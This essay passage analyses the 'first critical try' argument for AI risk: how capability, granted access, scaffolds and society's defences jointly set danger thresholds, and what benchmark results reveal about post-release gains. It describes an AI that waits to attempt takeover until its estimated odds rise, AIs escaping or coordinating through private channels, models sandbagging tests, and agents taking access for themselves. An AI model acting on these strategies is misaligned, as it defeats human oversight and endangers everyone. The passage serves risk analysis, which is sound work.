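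This reply doesn't show that the lessons will fail to carry over. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that Yudkowsky's argument is too abstract to establish that AI is different. Barak similarly sees a series of problems in which people use what they learned from the first n to handle the next one. He thinks there is no single "Game Day", because AI models are already deployed and people keep expanding what the models do. The two sides disagree about how much one step resembles the next, and the logic of the argument can't settle that.

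Even so, power that grows smoothly could produce a sudden change in behaviour. One commenter imagines an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, as it becomes smarter or gains resources. It behaves well for 22 days, then tries to take over on day 23, because it will try only when the estimate reaches 23%. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company would probably stop it, but the commenter didn't know how the company could then keep the AI from trying again at higher odds.

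Barak objected that this AI cares only about taking over and acts as a single entity. A misaligned AI with other covert goals would have reasons to misbehave earlier. If several companies were running many copies of similar models, some would probably make their attempts where people could catch them. Both expectations are reasonable, but they depend on the AIs being impatient or badly coordinated.

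Some of Barak's critics agree that people will see failures along the way but doubt that they will fix the causes. One critic thinks AI companies are already in a loop. A company notices a problem but invests too little in fixing it until it starts to hurt the company's products. By then the company can't afford to stop using the model while researchers look for a real solution, so it applies a patch that makes the bad behaviour rarer but leaves the rest harder to detect. The company then builds a more capable model, and the loop begins again.

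In Bob's case, the town would catch him taking bribes, give him a course on bribery and promote him. The town would then find fewer bribes, which would look like progress whether he had become honest or just better at hiding them. Barak doesn't claim that companies are sure to do better, and he wrote that humanity is "still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

### What has to be true of the grants

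Stepwise grants provide the safety that Barak and Barnett hope for only if people make them gradually, see what happens after each one and can take them back.

A gradual grant is one small enough that people could survive its failure. Self-driving cars are an example, since companies tested them in limited conditions before expanding. Software can spread much faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people don't necessarily rely on a tool once it's available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how a grant could become too large without anyone planning it. If one company's agent came to control almost every consumer device, a single fault could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

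People also have to notice failures and trace them to the AI. This is relatively easy after a car crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done and regulators have been slow to act. A company that uses its most powerful AI only internally may learn from the AI's failures, but outsiders won't. Barak himself thinks a scenario with no competition and only internal use is risky.

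An authority can revoke an AI's access most easily when the system has no way to resist. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo partly as a result. Barnett compares AI with electricity and treats the difficulty of rolling back a widely used technology as ordinary, which it is for most technologies. But if people come to depend on AI as they depend on electricity, they may be unable to withdraw its access even after a serious failure, and each further grant will add to power they can no longer take back. Withdrawing permission also does not remove access that an AI has taken for itself, as agents at OpenAI did in 2026.

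## The view that both set it, and what this does to the first critical try

An AI may be able to take some kinds of access for itself but have to wait for people to grant the rest, so capability and granted power can both affect when it becomes dangerous. On this joint view, a system enters the unrecoverable regime when its capability and affordances together pass a threshold that depends on how well the rest of the world can defend itself. Even Yudkowsky and Soares use joint wording in the Before and After supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that people must align an AI before it is "powerful enough and capable enough to kill you".

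### Capability, access and the world's defences

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get without help, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The definition covers both access that people grant and access that an AI takes. The trigger could be misaligned aims or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not make this state entirely safe. They expect society to reach it eventually, because economic and strategic pressures encourage people to use more capable systems for higher-stakes work and give them broader permissions.

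Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a similar idea as a function. An AI's potential to cause large effects on its own, Π, depends on its capability C, autonomy A, external access X, persistence P (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence S (how well it anticipates opposition and adapts to it):

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

They leave g unspecified and don't assume that the factors add up or multiply, or that raising one always raises the danger. A process may run for a long time under tight restrictions and do no harm, while one brief action may have lasting effects. People can use the function to decide what to check when a setup changes, but not to find the threshold.

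The Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI also consider the world's defences in their framework for models whose weights anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge risk by where people deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how resilient society is. They write that a change of environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. But they cover only misuse and accidents, leaving out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their framework therefore supports the joint view more directly for the lower thresholds in companies' policies than for the unrecoverable regime.

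The Chernobyl disaster shows how a design and the way people operate it can combine to cause an accident. Reactors of that type worked for years before one exploded during a safety test. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability*, at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how such a reactor could explode in those circumstances. A technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions. But the control system did not display a number that the operators needed to tell how close they were. A computer in a separate building had to calculate it.

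The reactor's design was flawed from the start, but it exploded only when operators ran it in a particular way. A company that connects another tool to its AI is in a similar position to those operators, except that nobody has yet worked out which number to display.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position from which an AI or group of AIs would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's 2024 essay on first critical tries distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how many AIs have to seek power, whether they work together and how quickly they would disempower humanity.

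| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without other AIs' cooperation | Plausible, if the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A set of AIs tries together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to hold others in check |
| Short-term correlation | A set of AIs seeks power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping AIs from communicating is not enough |
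| Long-term correlation | A set of AIs seeks power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to correct each case |

All four depend on how strong the AIs are relative to everyone else. No human today could take over the world without other humans' cooperation, and Carlsmith wants people to make sure the same stays true of every AI. An AI could become more capable without coming closer to a decisive advantage if the world's defences improved just as fast. It could also gain an advantage without changing if a war or natural disaster weakened those defences.

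Carlsmith worries that preventing any single AI from being able to disempower humanity may leave several AIs with enough power to do it together. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent AI working on cybersecurity, and supervising an AI whose behaviour people can't follow may require another AI. These AIs might have no unmonitored way to coordinate, though, so giving them a private message channel could matter more than giving any one of them a bank account.

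In the correlation cases, the AIs don't need to know about each other. One might escape from an AI company and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people may lose control of both. A war could prompt many AIs to make their attempts at once, and so could seeing one AI try.

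In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith uses the broader idea of a "global vulnerability condition". Humanity is in this condition if it keeps control only because people actively restrict what AIs can do, or because the AIs choose not to seize power when they have a real chance of success. He suggests that talk of a first critical try can mean that humanity will at some point enter this condition, which he thinks it is on course to do.

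In Carlsmith's account, an AI's options depend on its capabilities, its environment and its understanding of both. A new tool can add an option, but it can also make an existing one more attractive. Carlsmith uses the comparison of robbing a local drug store, where someone might have a real chance of getting away with it, but the risk of failure is still a reason not to try. An AI with more access may be less likely to fail, so the risk of failure deters it less.

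### A threshold of ten

Suppose we can express a system's performance as the amount of training compute (computing power used in training) that a bare model would need to match it. If a scaffold improves a model as much as tripling its training compute would, the scaffold has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. In this invented example, the bare model counts as 1 and the danger threshold is 10. The testers' setup doubles the model's performance, and two later additions multiply it by 3 and by 4.

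| Setup | Calculation | Result | Past the threshold of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 1 | 1 | No |
| Tested setup | 1 × 2 | 2 | No |
| Tested setup with both additions, if they overlap so that only the larger counts | 2 × 4 | 8 | No |
| Tested setup with both additions, if their gains combine fully | 2 × 3 × 4 | 24 | Yes |

The testers measure 2 and see room for a fivefold improvement before the threshold. One addition alone takes the system to 6 and the other alone takes it to 8, so neither uses up that room. Together, they may or may not cross the threshold. For example, if both mainly help the model catch its own mistakes, the second may add little to the first. If one helps it plan and the other lets it run code, their effects may combine almost fully.

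The larger addition alone brings the system to 8, so the smaller one, which would triple performance by itself, has to improve it by only another 25% to reach the threshold of 10. The system stays below the threshold only if the gains from the two additions overlap almost completely. Whether real additions bring gains this large has to be measured.

The threshold can move too. If defenders use the same model to repair weaknesses in important computer networks, the threshold might rise to 30, and even the system at 24 would stay below it. If a crisis weakened those defences and lowered the threshold to 7, the system at 8 would become dangerous even though the system itself had not changed.

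This arithmetic suits scaffolds better than permissions, which often make an action possible rather than multiply a model's ability. A payment card doesn't make a model reason better, so it would barely change most test scores, but it may determine whether the model can act on its reasoning. A single score also hides differences between tasks, since a tool may greatly improve a model's hacking and do nothing for its work in biology.

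Still, the example shows where the other two views disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable model to supply the later additions itself, which would make the testers' score of 2 misleading from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the bare model's score to keep rising whatever anyone does, and they seek safety by limiting what people add to it. Each view could be right about different systems, depending on how much access a model can take for itself and how much people withhold.

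### A thousand deployers

The example so far has one system, but a popular model has many deployers. Suppose there are 1,000 and each has a 0.1% chance of assembling a setup that crosses the threshold. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each deployer could truthfully say that a dangerous setup was very unlikely in their case. With 3,000 deployers, the probability of at least one dangerous setup would be about 95%.

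But the chances are not really independent, because all the deployers start from the same weights, and many will use the same scaffold, follow the same published instructions or receive the same update from a supplier. In the next table, each deployer's chance stays at 0.1% and only the number of deployers sharing a setup changes.

| How the deployers choose | Chance that at least one crosses | How many cross if any do |
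|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate setups | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten setups, each shared by 100 deployers | 1% | Usually 100 |
| One setup shared by all | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row, an average of one deployer crosses the threshold. Sharing makes a first crossing less likely but many simultaneous crossings more likely. This is especially worrying for the correlation kinds of advantage, where the danger comes from many AIs seeking power at around the same time. Tse and colleagues warn of a similar problem with accidents. When a few open models underlie many applications, a flaw in one model can cause failures across all the applications built on it.

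Deployers also influence each other. If a dangerous setup is good for business, competitors will copy it, which raises their own chances above 0.1%. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may notice the first dangerous setup and block the rest. The calculation can't show which effect is larger.

A dangerous setup leads to disaster only if the AI misbehaves. The deployers' risks are even more closely linked here because, as Carlsmith notes, copies of the same weights are highly correlated in their alignment. Hundreds of deployers might cross the threshold without harm if the weights produce good behaviour with wide access, but if they don't, the first deployer to cross might cause a disaster.

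The 63% figure also applies only if one deployer's setup can be dangerous by itself, as in the unilateral kind of advantage. With the other kinds, danger can arise without any deployer doing anything unusual. For example, humanity might recover if 200 companies' agents failed together, but not if 400 did.

### The argument without a release date

On the joint view, whether humanity would survive a failure depends on the AI's capability, the access people give it and the world's defences, and any of these can change after a test. This view is compatible with all four steps of the critical-try argument, including the claim that nobody could correct an unsurvivable failure afterwards. But it undermines the extra premise needed to place the try on release day, that nothing relevant changes after release. In the invented example, that premise fails as soon as a deployer combines the two additions.

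Yudkowsky and Soares don't need that premise, because their supplement's line between Before and After doesn't depend on a release date. Dropping the premise is a bigger problem for a safety policy that does most of its testing before release and treats a pass as final.

A later crossing only postpones the critical try, but the delay may change the odds of success. If a developer releases a model in March and customers cross the threshold in September, people have six months to watch it work at lower stakes. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can use what it learns to retrain the model or limit its tools. That experience helps much less if the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them and, as Tse and colleagues point out, corrections reach only those deployers who choose to install them.

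OpenAI's account of its strategy fits the joint view better than the idea of one decisive launch does. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it once expected a sudden transition to world-changing AI. It now sees the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and wants to make each system safe by learning from the one before. But if customers can cross a threshold between two releases, OpenAI also has to learn from what they build, which may differ a good deal from what it released.

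### Relying on a model's inability

In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith also expects many near-term arguments for an AI's safety to rest on the claim that it couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. Anyone who relies on that claim to avoid disaster, including when deciding to release the AI, is making a critical try with respect to the claim. Even if the AI has no known decisive advantage, people who have misjudged its abilities may not get a second chance.

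*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives two reasons to be careful with such a claim. A model may deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging), and further training or new tools may enable it to do more later. Better tests might catch sandbagging, but they can't prevent someone from adding a tool a year later. A developer can, however, leave a safety margin for expected improvements.

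In the invented example, the testers are right that the model can't reach 10 with their setup. Their claim becomes false when a deployer takes the system to 24. Each deployer who adds a tool is relying on that claim in untested conditions, usually without realising it. The release decision was a critical try that relied on the model's inability in March, and many more such tries will follow before anyone tests the model again.

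A developer could instead argue that the model has good aims. A new tool wouldn't falsify that claim in the same way, since a trustworthy model should still be trustworthy when given a payment card. But the developer's evidence about the model's aims also comes from how it behaved with the access it had during testing.

### When nobody decides to cross

If a system crosses the threshold after testing, there may be no single decision that anyone can identify as critical. For example, one company might supply a scaffold that triples performance, and its customer might add a tool that quadruples it. Neither addition would be dangerous by itself, and the customer might not know what is in the scaffold. Or humanity might become unable to recover once 400 companies have given their agents broad access, even if the 400th company was as careful as the first.

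Carlsmith notes that whether an AI "can take over" is not strictly a yes-or-no matter. An attempt succeeds with some probability, and successive systems may have increasing chances, rather than one AI gaining a decisive advantage at a single moment. A commenter on *Irretrievability* adds that if people hand over AI safety work to AIs, at least three things could count as the first critical try: the whole project of handing over, the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

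People may also pass the point of no return before any AI is able to take over. One reader objects to Carlsmith that people could make misaligned AIs essential to the world economy and discover only years later that they can't undo it. This could happen without anyone planning the dependence or noticing when it became too great.

This weakens the idea of a single try at an identifiable time, but it doesn't make a failure any easier to reverse. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that people get only one try at the whole transition, and his argument doesn't depend on knowing which step decided the outcome.

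In practice, losing the single decision may make matters worse. A developer can delay a launch, call in outside testers and ask its most cautious employees to look for problems. It can't take these precautions at the critical moment if it doesn't know when that is. It would have to watch for a gradual approach to the threshold instead, which the Chernobyl operators had trouble doing even though they knew which number mattered.

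### When deployers make the choice

A deployer knows more about the job, the other software involved and the damage a mistake could do, but the model's developer may know its weaknesses better than anyone. If the deployer chooses the tools and permissions, people who know less about the model may decide whether it crosses the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that deployers' choices matter a great deal for ordinary harms. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) finds that, for AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably not made consciously. A supplier's tests specify a task precisely, whereas a firm may describe it in a sentence, so good test results are a poor guide to what the agent will do for that firm. An agent failing to do what a firm wants is a long way from an unrecoverable failure, but similar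 gaps in instructions could occur in more dangerous settings.

Letting deployers choose the tools and access moves the critical try to them and spreads it among many people. If a single deployer can assemble a catastrophic setup, safety depends on the least careful one, and the others can't protect themselves by being careful. If the danger comes from all the setups together, what most deployers do matters more than one reckless company.

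In *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Barak describes a related image from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. People climb a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings a greater reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. Having many deployers is like having a thousand people on the ladder, any one of whom may reach the top rung first.

Barak objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold after which the game is over. His objection counts against a threshold that people can reach by adding a little access to today's systems, since they have already added a great deal of access without killing everyone. It counts less against higher thresholds, because experience before reaching a threshold would be the same whether or not crossing it is fatal.

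A developer can keep some control over its model after release. A company that hosts its own model can refuse to connect it to a bank, and can cut off a customer who removes every approval step. Deployers can also make a model safer than it was in its tests, for instance by limiting it to reading a database. The joint view implies that developers and deployers share responsibility, and the developer's share depends on how much control it keeps.

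### Several crossings with the same weights

One model can also cross the threshold more than once. It might cross at a hospital in September and at a bank in October, or a deployer might withdraw some access after a scare and restore it later. Repeated crossings challenge the idea of a *first* critical try more than a change of date does.

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, commenting on *Irretrievability*, expects several critical tries. He thinks each level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which people can reduce through work with weaker systems, such as alignment research and strengthening the world's defences. This repeats until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the problem from then on. Marks is describing increases in AI capability, but people could also face the same kind of risk repeatedly with one set of weights as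 they widen its access.

Another participant in the same discussion says that a try is more "firsty" the less it resembles all previous tries. Deflecting an asteroid with ten years' warning would be a very new task, and deflecting a similar one with six months' warning would be partly new. Giving the bank's agent the same access as the hospital's might be fairly familiar, since the weights are identical, but putting the model in charge of a power grid would be newer.

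Repeated crossings may therefore weaken the argument in one respect. If the model behaves well at the hospital, where it could have done catastrophic harm, that is better evidence about the bank than any low-stakes test. How much the total risk grows with each crossing also depends on what the crossings share. Suppose each has a 5% chance of disaster. If the chances are independent, ten crossings have about a 40% chance of at least one disaster. If a single fact about the weights determines whether the model causes a disaster, the total stays at 5%, because a model that passes the first crossing will pass them all.

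The real total could be anywhere between these figures, because the weights stay the same but each setting offers the AI different opportunities. An AI with selfish or patient aims might also behave well at the hospital because it expects a better chance at the bank. And people get this better evidence only by taking the first risk, so it can't make the hospital's own first crossing safer.

A system can also cross the threshold without a failure occurring, and people may be able to leave the unrecoverable regime before one does. If granted access put the system past the threshold, withdrawing it could bring the system back. Stix and colleagues want society to hold its state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", using restrictions, monitoring and emergency plans to keep a trigger from turning it into a catastrophe. People can then do more than try to get one launch right, but the precautions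 have to keep working for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

Whether withdrawing access helps depends on how quickly people notice trouble and respond. One commenter on *Irretrievability* restates Yudkowsky's argument in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Control fails when a system goes off course faster than its controller can correct it. A company that reviews its agents' permissions every month might catch a slow accumulation of power, but would probably be too late to stop an attack that took an hour. If the attack permanently disempowered humanity, nobody could withdraw the access afterwards, whether the AI had received it on release day or six months later.

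## How far later tools and scaffolds outrun the tested setup

How often a released model could cross a danger threshold depends partly on how much new tools and scaffolds can improve it without retraining. If the gains are usually small, a careful test before release remains a good guide to what customers can do with the same weights a year later. If tools and scaffolds often multiply a model's performance, as in the invented example with a threshold of ten, the test result may be out of date within months. Researchers have measured such gains since at least 2023, though mostly on tests of mathematics, programming and puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

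### Training compute as a common unit

A calculator helps a language model with arithmetic and a web browser helps it with factual questions, so it is hard to say which is the bigger improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its initial training, by expressing each improvement as an amount of training compute.

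1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p₁, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p₂.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that it would take to train a model that reaches p₂ without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Step 3 rarely has an exact answer, because few developers train a whole series of models that differ only in compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often calculated a minimum from published results. One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute.

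The survey covers five classes of enhancement, and only some of them change the model's weights.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Yes, in this example |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | No |
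| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that runs a model as an agent | More than 10 on a programming test | None | No |
| Solution choice | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 candidate answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | Not those of the model that answers, but someone has to train the verifier |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Yes |

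Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Some enhancements are expensive to run, however. LATS raised the cost per problem about 80-fold, which would be a heavy expense for a business with millions of queries but not for someone who needs one working attack.

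In the tool examples from 2023, researchers usually had to train a model to use a browser or calculator. The gains therefore reflect both the new tool and the changed weights. Developers now train models to call tools before release, so a deployer can often add another tool by changing settings and permissions, without any further training.

More training compute tends to improve performance on most tasks, whereas an enhancement may help with only one kind. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The gain was probably so large because the model was very bad at following instructions before that training.

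Developers have since built many of these techniques into their ordinary training. Current models already follow instructions and reason before they answer, so testers who run a model the way its customers would will capture those gains without adding the techniques themselves. Whether a model crosses a threshold after release then depends on how much further later tools and scaffolds can improve it.

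### METR's test of what was left to add

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to measure how much GPT-4 could improve with tools and scaffolds added after testing. It wanted a rough idea of the safety margin that testers should leave for such improvements, whether made by the developer or by reckless outsiders.

The 195 tasks fell into twelve groups and included repairing faulty servers, building a small website, copying a simple online game and answering hard science questions using the web. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight, and cybersecurity only 2%, from two tasks that the source website rated "Very Easy".

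The raw version of GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold that could only run code. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed about 30% with the same kind of scaffold. METR then adjusted the agent's prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

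OpenAI's further training had therefore helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. But that training changed the model's weights, which normally only the developer can do on this scale. The 8-point gain is closer to what a customer could add later.

METR concluded that testers should train a model competently for agent work before testing it, because a test of the raw model could miss most of what it will soon be able to do. After that training, dramatic further gains seemed hard to achieve, which would justify a smaller safety margin for a finished product than for a half-trained model.

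METR didn't consider the results conclusive and thought substantial improvement was still possible. Its researchers had left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. They also thought there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks, which developers have less reason to train for. However, they had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low and the benefit of OpenAI's training somewhat exaggerated.

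Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold when running the same model. So a deployer who adds software may unintentionally lower a model's effective capability.

A forecasting study by Eli and Joel for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues. They estimated very roughly how quickly people improve a system whose weights stay the same, which matters most if someone has published or stolen the weights. They judged the data insufficient and thought researchers still had to test how well different enhancements combine. In the invented example, whether the system crossed the threshold depended on this.

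### The same model with two scores

By 2026, researchers had much clearer comparisons of the same released model in two setups. Many come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

The scoring affects how to read the results. If a typical human needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

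min((h/a)², 1.15)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only a quarter of the credit. So a scaffold that reduces wasted moves can greatly raise the score, even if the model would have finished the level without it.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, with 49.8% and 97.5%. The setup can also change which model looks stronger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, but this is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the adapted setup.

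The adapter is a modest change to the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six levels of reasoning effort, the previous Astra model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without the adapter.

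The better setup also cost less, at about $19,000 for Astra's best run with the adapter compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. Customers had to pay much more for better results with LATS and similar scaffolds, but here both price and performance would give them reason to choose the setup that makes the model more capable.

OpenAI was already using these features in its products, so the gap doesn't prove that models gain 30 or more points after their tests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from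 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but a safety tester needs to find out what a model can do for its actual users, and the adapted setup is clearly better for that. A company that relied on the standard score would have underestimated what its customers could do with the model on release day.

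In these results, the newer model raised the score more than the better setup did. OpenAI gave Sol's official score as 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, about 55 points higher, and the adapter added another 37 points. This gives some support to the view that capability matters most, at least while developers release much stronger models every few months.

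### What outside developers added

A fairer measure of later improvement starts from a good setup and adds one thing. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) did this four months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared. It started with ordinary coding agents, which could already run programs and write their own notes, and added a log of every move and its result that the agents could search with code. No weights changed, and the instructions were only about 30 lines long.

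The log raised average scores on the 25 public games by 15.7 to 21 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Fox and colleagues also tried NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single session can take more than 10,000 actions. An agent that kept its log between games scored up to 2.2 times as much as one without a log.

GPT-5.5 is the most striking case. OpenAI reported its official score as 0.4%, but with the log it scored 41.2% on the public games. The log added at most 21 points, so the ordinary coding agent must have scored at least 20% without it. Much of the gap therefore came from software that customers already had, although the games behind the official score may also have been harder.

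Companies that sell agent software have reported larger jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a scaffold based on PRO-LONG, more than triple the official score of 30.16%. But the run covered 25 games, apparently the public ones, which anyone can practise on while designing a scaffold, whereas ARC Prize bases its main scores on unpublished games. The company also has a product to promote, so the gap of about 70 points is best treated as an upper limit on the scaffold's effect.

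Agno, another agent-software company, raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on public games from 37.33 to 96.42 by giving it notes written by a stronger model. The notes presumably contained much of what the weaker model would otherwise have had to work out. Someone could do the same for a dangerous task, much as a hacking manual gives a model skills it lacked in Sharkey and colleagues' example. If so, each new model may increase what people can do with older ones, including those tested long ago.

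Outsiders also try many more setups than a company can with a small testing team and a few weeks. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two ARC Prize contests of 2026. The best score among thousands of entries will partly reflect luck. Fox and colleagues found that scores varied considerably from run to run, and their highest figure, 97.4% for Fable 5, is based on the better of two attempts at each game.

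*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes top results to many complementary choices rather than any single component. This suggests that gains from separate enhancements can accumulate when one designer chooses them to fit together. But the choices included compressing the model and, in one submission for each contest, training it further, so the result doesn't show how much scaffolding alone can do.

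### When more software adds little

Other results from *PRO-LONG*, however, show that once an agent had the log and could search it with code, further aids such as special note-writing tools added little. More elaborate scaffolds didn't do much better than the simple log either. One scaffold with about 600 lines of instructions and two assistant agents scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. That was about four points more than the simple log, but it used 5.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). With Opus 4.6, the simple log beat a scaffold in which one agent directed four others.

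All these scaffolds help a model keep track of what it has learned, so their gains probably overlap. The log helped most clearly in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules and the player must remember earlier events. Giving a second memory system to an agent that already has a good one resembles the case in the invented example where only the larger addition counts. An addition that removed a different obstacle might still bring a large gain.

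Models also build some of the missing software themselves. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to read the board, plan routes and check its predictions when ARC Prize gave it the PRO-LONG setup. In one maze game, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving guards. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games in the Strands Agents run. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough model to supply later additions for itself, and models already do this for this kind of software. People still had to give both models an environment to run the code in, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its environment.

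Models that can write their own scaffolds may, over time, make elaborate scaffolds less important and basic access more important. A customer who lets such a model run code may in effect have given it much of any scaffold it can write.

Some apparent gains come mainly from a badly run first test. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% in its default mode. The first test used its long reasoning mode, in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. A similar edit to a model that rarely got stuck raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. This experiment changed a model's weights, but a poor baseline can exaggerate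 the benefit of a scaffold in the same way.

### Weak tests and later inventions

The reason a second setup beats the first matters for the critical-try argument. If testers used a worse setup than the one customers already had, the model didn't become more capable after release, and it may already have crossed the threshold without the testers knowing. If someone invents a better scaffold after release, the model may not cross the threshold until then.

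The gap between the standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3 is mostly of the first kind. The log that Fox and colleagues added is closer to the second kind, because they compared it with a working coding agent. But a complete record of past moves is simple enough that a good tester might have thought of it before release. METR's 8 points also measure what outsiders could add to a finished product, though METR used a weaker model and couldn't rule out that the gain was due to chance.

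On this evidence, later improvements to a well-tested model tend to be real but much smaller than the most dramatic comparisons imply. A gain of 15 to 20 points could still take a model past a threshold if it started close to it. It is unclear how much extra training compute would produce the same gain, because estimating that requires scores from comparable models trained with different amounts of compute.

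Testers can also miss capabilities even when they have the tools they need. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what its users want, and most useful to people who know how to draw that intelligence out. He also warns users to watch for sandbagging, so testers might miss some of what skilled users can get from the model.

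### From puzzles to hacking

A higher score on a puzzle game doesn't put anyone in danger. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A hacker, by contrast, may face defenders who change passwords or disconnect machines during the attack.

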